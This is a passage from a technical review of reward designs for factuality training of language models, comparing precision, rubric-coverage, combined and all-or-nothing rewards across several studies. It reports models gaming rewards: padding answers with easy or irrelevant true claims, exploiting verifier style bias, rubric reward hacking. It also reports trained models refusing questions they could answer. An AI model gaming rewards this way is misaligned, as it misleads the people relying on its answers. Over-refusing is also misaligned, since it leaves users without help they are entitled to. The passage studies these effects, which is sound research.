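| Online, all three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| Online, all three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Fine-tuning on the most precise answers raised precision by 11 points, but the average answer lost six supported claims, a quarter of what it had. Choosing answers by S/T makes this loss of detail likely, since a short answer has fewer chances to contain an error.

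The online run that rewarded precision alone raised the detail level to 30.0 supported claims per answer, compared with 17.5 at the start of the run and 23.5 for the untrained model. Its answers had slightly fewer claims in total than the untrained model's, about 40 instead of 46, because they had less than half as many unsupported claims. These results don't fit well with the paper's introduction, which reports that rewarding factuality alone made the model write much shorter and less detailed answers. Those answers may have come from earlier experiments.

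### Why the precision-only answers did not shrink

A likely reason, though Chen and colleagues didn't test it, is the extra 1 in the denominator. Among the five candidate claims used earlier, plain precision was highest with one claim, but S/(T + 1) was highest with three. Adding a claim with probability p of being true raises the expected score when

$$\frac{S+p}{T+2} > \frac{S}{T+1} \;\iff\; p > \frac{S}{T+1}$$

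As with plain precision, the inclusion threshold is the answer's current score, but that score is now lower, especially for short answers. An answer with T claims, all of them true, scores T/(T + 1), which is 0.5 for one claim, 0.75 for three and 0.9 for nine. When online training began, the average answer had about 17.5 supported claims out of 31, for a score of roughly 0.55, so cutting it down to one certain claim would have lowered its score to 0.5.

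This can explain why the answers didn't collapse, but not why they gained supported claims. At a constant precision of 56%, going from 31 claims to 40 raises S/(T + 1) by only about 0.004. The extra 1 doesn't rule out moderate shortening either, since an answer with nine claims, all supported, would score 0.9, well above the trained model's roughly 0.73.

Adding easy claims raises the score far more than adding length at the same precision. If the nine extra claims each have a 97% chance of being true, the score rises from 0.55 to 0.64. Such claims would also raise plain precision. The model may have gained supported claims partly by adding easy ones, and its win rate of 43.5% is consistent with that. Part of the gain may also be a recovery from the fine-tuning stage, which had cut the detail level below that of the untrained model.

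The clearest examples of shrinking answers come from stricter rewards. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave credit for accuracy only if every claim in an answer was supported. The small model Qwen3 4B went from 16.6 claims per biography to 8.0 or 5.2, depending on how they treated its reasoning, even though they separately penalized answers with little information.

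*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a similar result with a reward for grounding alone, which seems to have required support for every sentence. In early runs with one model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. With Qwen3 4B, the grounding score rose from 0.214 to 0.412, while coverage of a rubric of required content fell from 0.459 to 0.334. Dropping doubtful sentences raises an all-or-nothing reward much more than it raises S/(T + 1).

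### Whether answers get less relevant

Chen and colleagues saw the problem in an early experiment. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and a high detail level but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

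Their win rates suggest that this wasn't an isolated case. Length-matched preference training kept the detail level up, but quality still fell, with GPT-4o preferring the trained model's answers only 37.8% of the time. Online training on precision alone did somewhat better, at 43.5%.

Adding a reward for detail lowered the win rate to 36.9%, even though both precision and the number of supported claims rose. The average answer had 8.3 more supported claims than in the precision-only run and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. About 95% of the additional claims were therefore supported, compared with about three quarters of the claims in the precision-only answers. Padding would likely produce this pattern, and when Chen and colleagues examined the answers, they found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

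The detail reward had a surprisingly large effect. With λ = 0.01, going from 30 supported claims to 38 adds about 0.002 to the reward, while correcting one false claim in a 40-claim answer adds 0.024. Some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

The relevance term seems to have solved most of the problem with little loss of precision or detail. It raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, while precision fell by 1.6 points and the average answer lost one supported claim. Winning the judge's preference added 0.1 to the reward, about as much as correcting four false claims in an answer with 40 claims. This version became the paper's main model. Raising the weight on detail to 0.1 lowered the win rate to 45.7%, even with the relevance term in place.

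However, a win rate is an indirect measure of relevance. GPT-4o may also have judged against the answers because of their style, or because they left out details that the untrained model had included, true or not. Chen and colleagues did not count irrelevant claims or have people check their results. The untrained model was the judge during training, so the higher win rate at least carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o.

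The earlier studies provide little more. Tian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check whether each claim was relevant, but dropped the check for biographies because nearly all the claims were. For the medical questions, their table counts claims as true only if they are both correct and relevant, and those numbers did not fall.

### A comparison on one base model

Amatya and colleagues measured relevance more directly, using a language model to judge whether each supported claim was relevant to the question. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, the model Chen and colleagues had used, with five published methods and scored all the results in the same way. In two of the methods, FLAME and FactGRPO, the main reward is a form of precision. The other three, FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH, use different rewards.

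The table covers the versions that wrote long answers. "Filler" is the share of supported claims that the relevance filter removed, calculated from the average counts.

| Version | Precision, biographies | Filler, biographies | Precision, general questions | Filler, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 12% | 61.8% | 20% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 8% | 62.1% | 20% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 11% | 59.8% | 20% |
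| KnowRL | 28.1% | 12% | 58.2% | 19% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 11% | 62.4% | 25% |

None of these methods raised precision by a meaningful amount. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers, but the untrained model's answers had about as much of this filler as the trained models' answers. FactGRPO had a larger share of filler only on general questions, 25% against 20%, and the relevance filter is too unreliable for such a small difference to mean much.

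Still, some of the answers that earned high rewards closely resemble the one about Leon Wildes. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with FactGRPO said it wasn't sure it had any information about him, and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision term. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model wrote about the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. These examples come from a first run that left out the relevance term by mistake, but the term would have added at most 0.1 to any answer's reward.

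FAITH's one-word replies are weak evidence against precision rewards. Its biographies averaged 3 words, compared with 274 for the untrained model, but they were already that short after supervised fine-tuning on short reference answers, before any reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning also accounts for most of the loss of detail in FactGRPO. The number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 for the untrained model to 10.3 after fine-tuning, then to 10.1 after online training. Chen and colleagues saw a similar drop after fine-tuning on the most precise answers, but in their experiments online training more than reversed it.

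The results may differ because the reproduction did only a tenth of the published online training and trained a small adapter instead of all the model's weights. The average reward rose by only 0.014 over the run, while individual batches varied by as much as 0.9, so the run can't show much about the side effects of raising the reward.

The other methods have limits too. Amatya and colleagues trained each one only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. All the versions in this comparison used small adapters on the same 8-billion-parameter model. FLAME's fine-tuning data came from people and from Llama 2 70B, even though the method is supposed to use the model's own answers to factual questions. Lin and colleagues' pilot study suggests that the source of the data matters.

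A separate reproduction of FLAME came closer to the original. Amatya and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 2 70B and compared FLAME with standard training for instruction following. Precision on biographies was 2.6 points higher with FLAME, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. But FLAME's win rate was 37.7%, while Lin and colleagues reported 51.2% and concluded that their method did not reduce helpfulness. The reproduction had to replace the original reward models, which are not public, and used a newer judge, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

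### The results side by side

The next table compares results before and after training. For Chen and colleagues, "before" always means the untrained model. For Wang and colleagues, the number of supported claims is the average number of claims multiplied by the share supported, with one figure for each way of treating the model's reasoning.

| Study | Reward or selection rule | Precision | Supported claims | Judge's preference |
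|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Llama 2, biographies | S/T, in pairs | 70.1% → 89.5% | 12.2 → 17.1 | Not measured |
| Lin and colleagues, biographies | S/T, in pairs | 44.7% → 47.1% | 21.1 → 19.8 | 27.1% → 40.8%, against the instruction-trained version |
| Chen and colleagues | Highest S/T of ten answers | 45.0% → 55.9% | 23.5 → 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | S/T, in pairs of similar length | 45.0% → 67.8% | 23.5 → 25.7 | 37.8% |
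| Chen and colleagues | S/(T + 1), online | 45.0% → 69.7% | 23.5 → 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | S/(T + 1) and relevance, online | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Amatya and colleagues, biographies | FLAME | 35.1% → 33.8% | 12.0 → 10.6 | Not measured on this model |
| Amatya and colleagues, biographies | FactGRPO, a tenth of the training | 35.1% → 34.2% | 12.0 → 10.1 | About a third, by the training judge |
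| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 4B, biographies | Every claim must pass | 28.7% → 52.2% or 75.7% | 4.8 → 2.7 or 6.1 | Not measured |

Precision training doesn't reliably reduce the number of true claims. Among the precision methods, the number fell most when models were trained to imitate the most precise of ten answers, and rose most with FactTune and with online training. The evidence that precision training makes answers less relevant is stronger, but it comes mainly from Chen and colleagues' win rates. These fell below 50% in both of their precision-only methods after the fine-tuning stage and recovered when they rewarded relevance.

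### Whether answers get more hedged

The table has no column for hedging because none of these studies counted hedged or vague claims before and after training. The direct evidence on hedging is a few printed answers, some refusal rates and a comparison of writing style.

The comparison of style is, if anything, evidence against hedging. Tian and colleagues found that FactTune's answers had simpler, more direct sentences. GPT-4 rated them less conversational than the earlier model's in 31 of 40 cases for Llama 1 and 21 of 32 for Llama 2. But direct answers can still be vague, and GPT-4 wasn't asked about vagueness.

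Chen and colleagues print two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York that show claims becoming less specific after training. The untrained model's answer gave the emergency department over 170,000 visits a year and included a date and a founder for the psychiatric ward, details that Chen and colleagues mark as false. The trained model's answer described the department only as one of the busiest in the city and the hospital as having a notable history in psychiatric care. It also included the street address, which the untrained model had left out. The vaguer wording replaced errors, which is what a reader would want when a model can't produce the correct figure. But the trained model's answer also included the claim that the hospital adapted "to the needs of the city", which would be true of nearly any old hospital.

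Lin and colleagues describe a similar pattern in two biographies. The model probably had little knowledge of Marianne McAndrew, and the FLAME version wrote a relatively short answer about her, while the version trained for instruction following wrote a detailed one with many errors. Both versions wrote detailed and mostly correct answers about the better-known Ji Sung. Writing less about the lesser-known person looks like sensible caution, but two examples are too few to show how often FLAME does this.

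On one set of factual questions, training for precision alone made answers 23% longer on average, with 20% fewer claims. This could mean more hedging or more explanation. Claims per unit of length fell by 35%, but they also fell by 23% after training for instruction following, so much of the drop isn't specific to precision training.

Refusals are easier to count, and they rose on some questions and fell on others. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, the FactGRPO model declined more TruthfulQA questions than the untrained model but fewer SimpleQA questions (41% against 81%). Both changes had already appeared after the fine-tuning stage, so the online reward didn't cause them. In a human evaluation, Wang and colleagues' trained Qwen3 4B refused about 30% of the biography questions. Their training also included short questions on which a refusal received a higher reward than a wrong answer, and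 they attribute the refusals to those questions.

Researchers could settle the question by applying the earlier tests for hedged and vague claims to the answers they already have from before and after training.

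## Training on coverage, combined rewards and all-or-nothing rewards

Rewards for coverage have the opposite fault to rewards for precision, because they take little account of what an answer contains beyond the required content. They usually rely on a rubric of weighted items for each question, such as "gives 74 °C as the safe internal temperature". A verifier model decides which items the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

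$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here w is the weight of an item, and s is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if not. This is a recall score. A new claim may meet another item and rarely undoes one already met, so the inclusion threshold is close to zero. Any claim with a slight chance of meeting an item is worth adding, and filler does not lower the score.

### What coverage rewards do to answers

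In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on rubrics for about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on rubrics for science questions. They trained on each set twice, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then checked the verifiers' verdicts.

With the weak verifier, a growing share of the model's new credit was undeserved. All three frontier models rejected 39% of the newly credited rubric weight early in medical training and 65% by the end. With the strong verifier, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

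But better verdicts didn't fix the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges that saw the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

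Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the balance of the rubrics, which give about 90% of their weight to content the answer includes and less than 9% to the absence of errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of "presence" items that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "absence" items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This evidence is correlational, with one training run per setting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more controlled set-up, planting known biases in the judge.

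The ratings for factual correctness could be lower even if the share of false claims didn't rise, because the judges' instructions tie the rating to the number of errors, with the lowest rating for five or more. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question over the course of training, answers that met more presence items tended to have more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01). The longer answers probably had more errors mainly because they had more claims, but any of those errors could still harm a patient who acts on it.

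### A reward for what is needed and correct

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a precision term to the coverage reward. Its method, FORK, scores an answer in five steps.

1. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each and drops greetings, headings and transitions.
2. For each rubric item that the answer meets, a grader model lists the units that help to meet it. The item has one credit, which those units share equally.
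3. Each unit's credits are added up. The grader sets a threshold for the answer, and a unit counts as necessary if its total reaches that threshold.
4. The grader separately judges whether each unit is factually correct. One error in a unit is enough to fail it.
5. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. The reward is the weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage, $F_\beta$, the same formula that TREC used for definition questions.

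A β above 1 gives coverage more weight. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty.)

Sharing the credit discourages repetition. If five sentences all warn about *Salmonella*, each gets 0.2, and with a threshold of 0.5 none of them counts as necessary. The rule is harsher than removing duplicates, which would keep one sentence. It could also penalize an item that needs five sentences to explain.

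The chicken answers' scores depend heavily on the rubric. The table gives their FORK scores with β = 1 under two rubrics, one with C's five claims and one with all 20 facts from the two full recipes. It assumes equal weights, one claim per unit and perfect verdicts.

| Answer | Coverage, 5 items | FORK, 5 items | FORK, 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: short, right temperature | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
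| B: wrong thermometer date | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| A: wrong temperature | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| E: wrong temperature, padded | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| D: vague, no temperature | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Padding finally lowers E's score under both rubrics. But the short rubric counts most of B's cooking instructions as unnecessary. The long rubric ranks both dangerous recipes above C and doesn't distinguish A from B unless the temperature has a larger weight.

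FORK also still rewards guessing. Suppose an answer has n units, of which G are necessary and correct, and each of these meets a different one of the rubric's M equally weighted items. The score then simplifies, and so does the threshold for adding a unit that would meet another item if it were true:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,G}{n+\beta^2 M} \qquad p > \frac{G}{n+\beta^2 M}$$

With β = 1, this score is F1 at K, where K is the number of rubric items and only necessary claims earn credit. A filler claim can't earn credit, so it always lowers the score. But if a model has written only the other four essentials of the five-item rubric, adding a temperature raises its expected score whenever the temperature has more than a 44% chance of being correct. With β = 1.25, which Ryu and colleagues also tried, the threshold is 34%.

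### How much FORK improved answers

Ryu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows results on RubricHub-Medical, the source of the rubrics, and on HealthBench. All numbers except length are percentages, and the win rates are against the untrained model.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length in characters | Win rate | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – | – |
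| Coverage alone | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6 | 22.1 |
| A judge's preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 | 74.1 |

The abstract compares FORK's win rates, 68.0% on RubricHub-Medical and 74.1% on HealthBench, with 10.6% and 22.1% for "the original recall-based reward". The lower figures are actually for OnlineRubrics, a rival method that adds rubric items during training, and rewarding coverage alone did even worse.

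With β = 1, answers are 2.6 times shorter than after training on coverage alone, and coverage is three points lower, which the paper describes as similar. With β = 1.25, answers are 2.1 times shorter and coverage is 35.8%, as high as with coverage alone. Both settings produce longer answers than the untrained model.

The model trained on coverage alone is also a very weak baseline in this comparison. Its answers average 9,195 characters, so many probably hit the 2,000-token training limit. In one printed example, the model answers a question about allergies and coughing, ends with "Stay well!", and then starts again, repeating this several times until the text breaks off.

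Training on a judge's preference alone came within three points of FORK's win rate on both tests. FORK had a clearer advantage in coverage, 32.5% against 27.5%. Its answers were no more accurate than the untrained model's. They were rated 4.81 for factual correctness, against 4.90 for the untrained model and 3.77 for training on coverage alone, so FORK mostly prevented the loss of accuracy that coverage training causes. FORK's answers did score higher than the untrained model's on completeness and safety.

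Win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues first used instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, under which a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. When they switched to a different set, the win rate of a simpler variant of FORK, in which the grader decides directly whether each unit is necessary, rose from 44.0% to 84.6%, level with FORK's 84.8%. Another variant, with criteria written before training, rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. FORK did well under both sets, but how it compares with the variants depends on which set is used.

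The necessity judgements are the least reliable part of the method. When the grader judged necessity directly, its verdicts correlated with those of three frontier models at only 0.53, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. Sharing credits seems to help. In 40 answers from the untrained model, Ryu and colleagues deleted the units that FORK had marked unnecessary, and coverage hardly fell until 40% of the units were gone. When they deleted units that direct judgements had marked unnecessary, coverage fell steadily. The harmonic mean also matters. When they trained on the plain average of precision and coverage instead, coverage dropped to 26.2%, because higher precision could make up for the loss.

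### A target of 100 claims

Combined rewards are older than FORK. In *FACTALIGN*, Huang and Chen (2024) labelled an answer good if its F1 at 100 was above 0.75 and bad otherwise, and trained models to make good answers more likely. They also labelled each sentence, counting it as good only if the evidence supported all its claims. The sentence labels help avoid rewarding a false sentence just because it appears in a good answer, and the recall term in F1 discourages very short answers.

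The target is extreme for most questions. An answer without a single error needs 61 claims to pass the cut-off, and one with 80% precision needs 89. All five chicken answers would count as bad. (The recall formula printed in the paper counts false claims too, but the reported scores fit the usual definition, so this is probably a slip.)

Huang and Chen tested their models on LongFact, with an added request for as many details and examples as possible.

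| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | F1 at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 66.8 → 135.1 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 61.7% → 86.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 81.5 → 106.7 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 66.9% → 82.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 121.5 → 132.6 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 80.0% → 87.3% |

These small models are now dated, but the pattern fits the formula well. Gemma started with about 52 supported claims per answer, furthest below the target of 100, and mostly gained length. Llama started with about 87, so it had less to gain from length, and mostly gained precision. The formula may not be the only reason for the longer answers, because the training mix also included general preference data, which Huang and Chen note tends to make answers longer. The gains also may not carry over to other set-ups, since Amatya and colleagues reproduced the method and improved F1 at 100 by only 2.7 points.

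### A checklist of facts the model can state

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed target with a checklist for each question. The model answers the question eight times before training. An extractor lists the claims, a verifier checks them against Wikipedia, and the supported ones, without duplicates and unimportant items, form the checklist. During training, each fact on the list is either consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If c, d and m are the three counts, then

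$$\text{recall} = \frac{c}{c+d+m} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{c}{c+d}$$

A third term covers claims outside the checklist. A small model, trained on claims that the verifier had supported or refuted, estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, and the term is the average. The factual reward is

$$\kappa \cdot \text{recall} + \gamma \cdot \text{precision} + \mu \cdot \text{truthfulness}$$

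where the three weights add up to 1. Smaller terms cover general quality, format and length.

The checklist contains only facts that the model has stated at least once, so the reward doesn't push it to state facts it never learned. In Lin and colleagues' pilot study, training on looked-up biographies produced more false claims, which suggests that pushing a model to state such facts is risky.

Unlike F1 at K, the checklist terms also penalize a wrong fact more than a missing one. In one of their tests, Li and colleagues used only the checklist, with κ = 1/3 and γ = 2/3. Suppose C's five claims form the checklist and an answer gets the four claims other than the temperature right. With those weights, the answer would score 1 with the right temperature, 0.93 with none and 0.80 with a wrong one. The model should therefore state a temperature only if it is more than two thirds sure, and changing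 the weights would change that threshold.

The checklist can't include a fact that the model never gets right. If all eight answers give 54 °C, the safe temperature won't be on the checklist, and only the truthfulness term can penalize the error. That term is an average, so adding true filler can raise it, although the length penalty and the quality term counteract this. Li and colleagues report that rewards based on FActScore consistently traded recall for precision, while their method achieved the best balance of the two, measured by F1.

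### Rewarding only answers without contradictions

An all-or-nothing reward discourages padding in another way. True filler doesn't raise the reward, whether or not the answer contains an error. But the model's answers may also become shorter, as they did when Wang and colleagues required every claim to pass.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a more lenient test. Its reward, Binary RAR ("retrieval-augmented reward"), is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of web passages, and 0 otherwise. The verifier checks the whole answer at once instead of extracting claims, which makes training two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

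Answers pass far more often when their claims are tested for contradiction instead of support. Of the 320 claims that Song and colleagues had people judge, the evidence contradicted 2.8% and supported 55%. If every claim in a 30-claim answer independently had those chances, the answer would pass a contradiction test 43% of the time and a support test practically never. Training relies on comparing several answers to the same question, so a reward that is nearly always zero provides no useful signal. The contradiction test also avoids most false rejections due to missing evidence, but it passes an invented detail about an obscure person whenever no retrieved page contradicts it.

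For the chicken question, C and D earn 1, while A, B and E earn 0. B loses as much for a wrong date for a thermometer as A does for the dangerous temperature, and a useful short answer earns the same reward as a vague one.

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with this reward and, for comparison, with a reward equal to the share of claims that VeriScore's checks support. The table gives the percentage of claims that the evidence did not support and the score on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to general instructions.

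| Training | Unsupported, biographies | Unsupported, other subjects | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 53.9 |

The fall from 76.2% to 45.8% is for biographies alone, though the paper's introduction gives it as the result for long answers. The 39.3% cut in the abstract fits the average of the two sets, which fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The evaluation required claims to be supported, so the improvement held under a stricter test than the one used in training.

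Training with Binary RAR lowered the AlpacaEval score by 0.8 points (1.4% of the starting score), while training with the VeriScore reward lowered it by 12.5 points (22.8%). On long answers, then, Binary RAR's main advantage over the VeriScore reward was that it preserved quality. It was only slightly better at removing unsupported claims, and the two were almost equal on subjects other than biographies.

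The comparison is somewhat unfair to continuous rewards. The VeriScore reward had no relevance term like the one that brought the win rate back above 50% in FactGRPO. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training when a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, including AlpacaEval. This rule helped keep Binary RAR's loss small, whereas the reported VeriScore model was well past the limit. An earlier version of that model might have lost less quality, but it probably would have removed fewer unsupported claims.

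### What the KL penalty preserves

If the claims in an answer are independent, and claim i has probability $q_i$ of not being contradicted, the expected reward is the product of all the $q_i$. Every uncertain claim lowers this product, so the inclusion threshold is 1. An answer with nothing to contradict has the highest expected reward. Without other incentives, training would favour answer D or no answer at all.

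The KL penalty is what works against this. For a penalty of strength β and a starting model π₀, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Training raises the probability of every error-free answer by the same factor relative to answers with errors. When β is small, the trained model writes almost only error-free answers, in the same proportions as the starting model did. If the starting model wrote answers like C four times as often as answers like D, the trained model does too.

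However, long answers are less likely to be error-free, so the mix of lengths changes. Suppose half of a model's answers are long and half are short, and that 10% of the long answers and 80% of the short ones are error-free.

| Answers | Before, per 100 | Error-free | Share of error-free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 50 | 5 | 11% |
| Short | 50 | 40 | 89% |

Keeping only the error-free answers cuts the share of long answers from 50% to 11%. A stronger penalty keeps more long answers but also more errors. With β = 1, a third of the answers would be long, and 31% of all answers would still contain an error. So the penalty prevents the model from giving no answers, but the answers still get shorter.

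Chen, Asai and colleagues saw both effects. A penalty strength of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers and a lower AlpacaEval score, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. These values aren't comparable with the β in the example, because their training algorithm rescales the rewards. In the main experiment, the number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6.

Yet the average number of correct claims barely fell, from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the net drop was in claims that the evidence did not support. This is good evidence that the model kept its detail, at least on biographies, and the steady AlpacaEval score also suggests this. But the averages don't show whether the model kept the same correct claims or swapped specific ones for easier ones. It could also have lost detail about some people and gained it about others.

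The result may depend on how inaccurate the model was to begin with. More than two thirds of the claims in its biographies were unsupported, so it could drop many claims without losing much. By contrast, in Zhao and colleagues' tests, about nine in ten of the extra claims in GPT-4o's longer biographies were true, so an all-or-nothing reward that shortened those biographies would probably remove mostly true claims.

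Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested why their reward worked. A yes-or-no reward for having at least half the claims supported still lowered the quality of answers. Rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction produced true but less relevant statements. When the reward was a rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. They conclude that the reward needs to be binary and based on a verdict on the whole answer. They didn't test a reward that checks claims separately and requires all of them to pass, so the comparison doesn't show whether judging the answer as a whole is essential.

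### Why the model didn't refuse everything

Under Binary RAR, "I don't know" earns as much as a correct answer. This is a stronger incentive to refuse than in KnowRL, where a refusal earned half as much as a correct answer. Most of Amatya and colleagues' KnowRL runs still ended in near-total refusal. Yet Qwen3 8B trained with Binary RAR declined only 55.2% of the short factual questions in PopQA and 27.5% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

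The formula for the best model suggests why. Suppose that in 100 attempts at one question, the starting model is right 30 times, wrong 68 times and declines twice. If the 68 wrong answers are removed, the model is right 94% of the time and declines 6% of the time. On a question where every attempt is either wrong or a refusal, only the refusals remain. The KL penalty therefore ties refusals to what the model knew before training, if training stays close to this ideal.

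The real model was still far from the ideal but moved toward it. On PopQA, its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, and wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions. (The abstract's "44.4% fewer" is the drop in percentage points; the relative drop is 62%.) When Chen, Asai and colleagues told the model to answer every question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it still had the knowledge it was declining to use.
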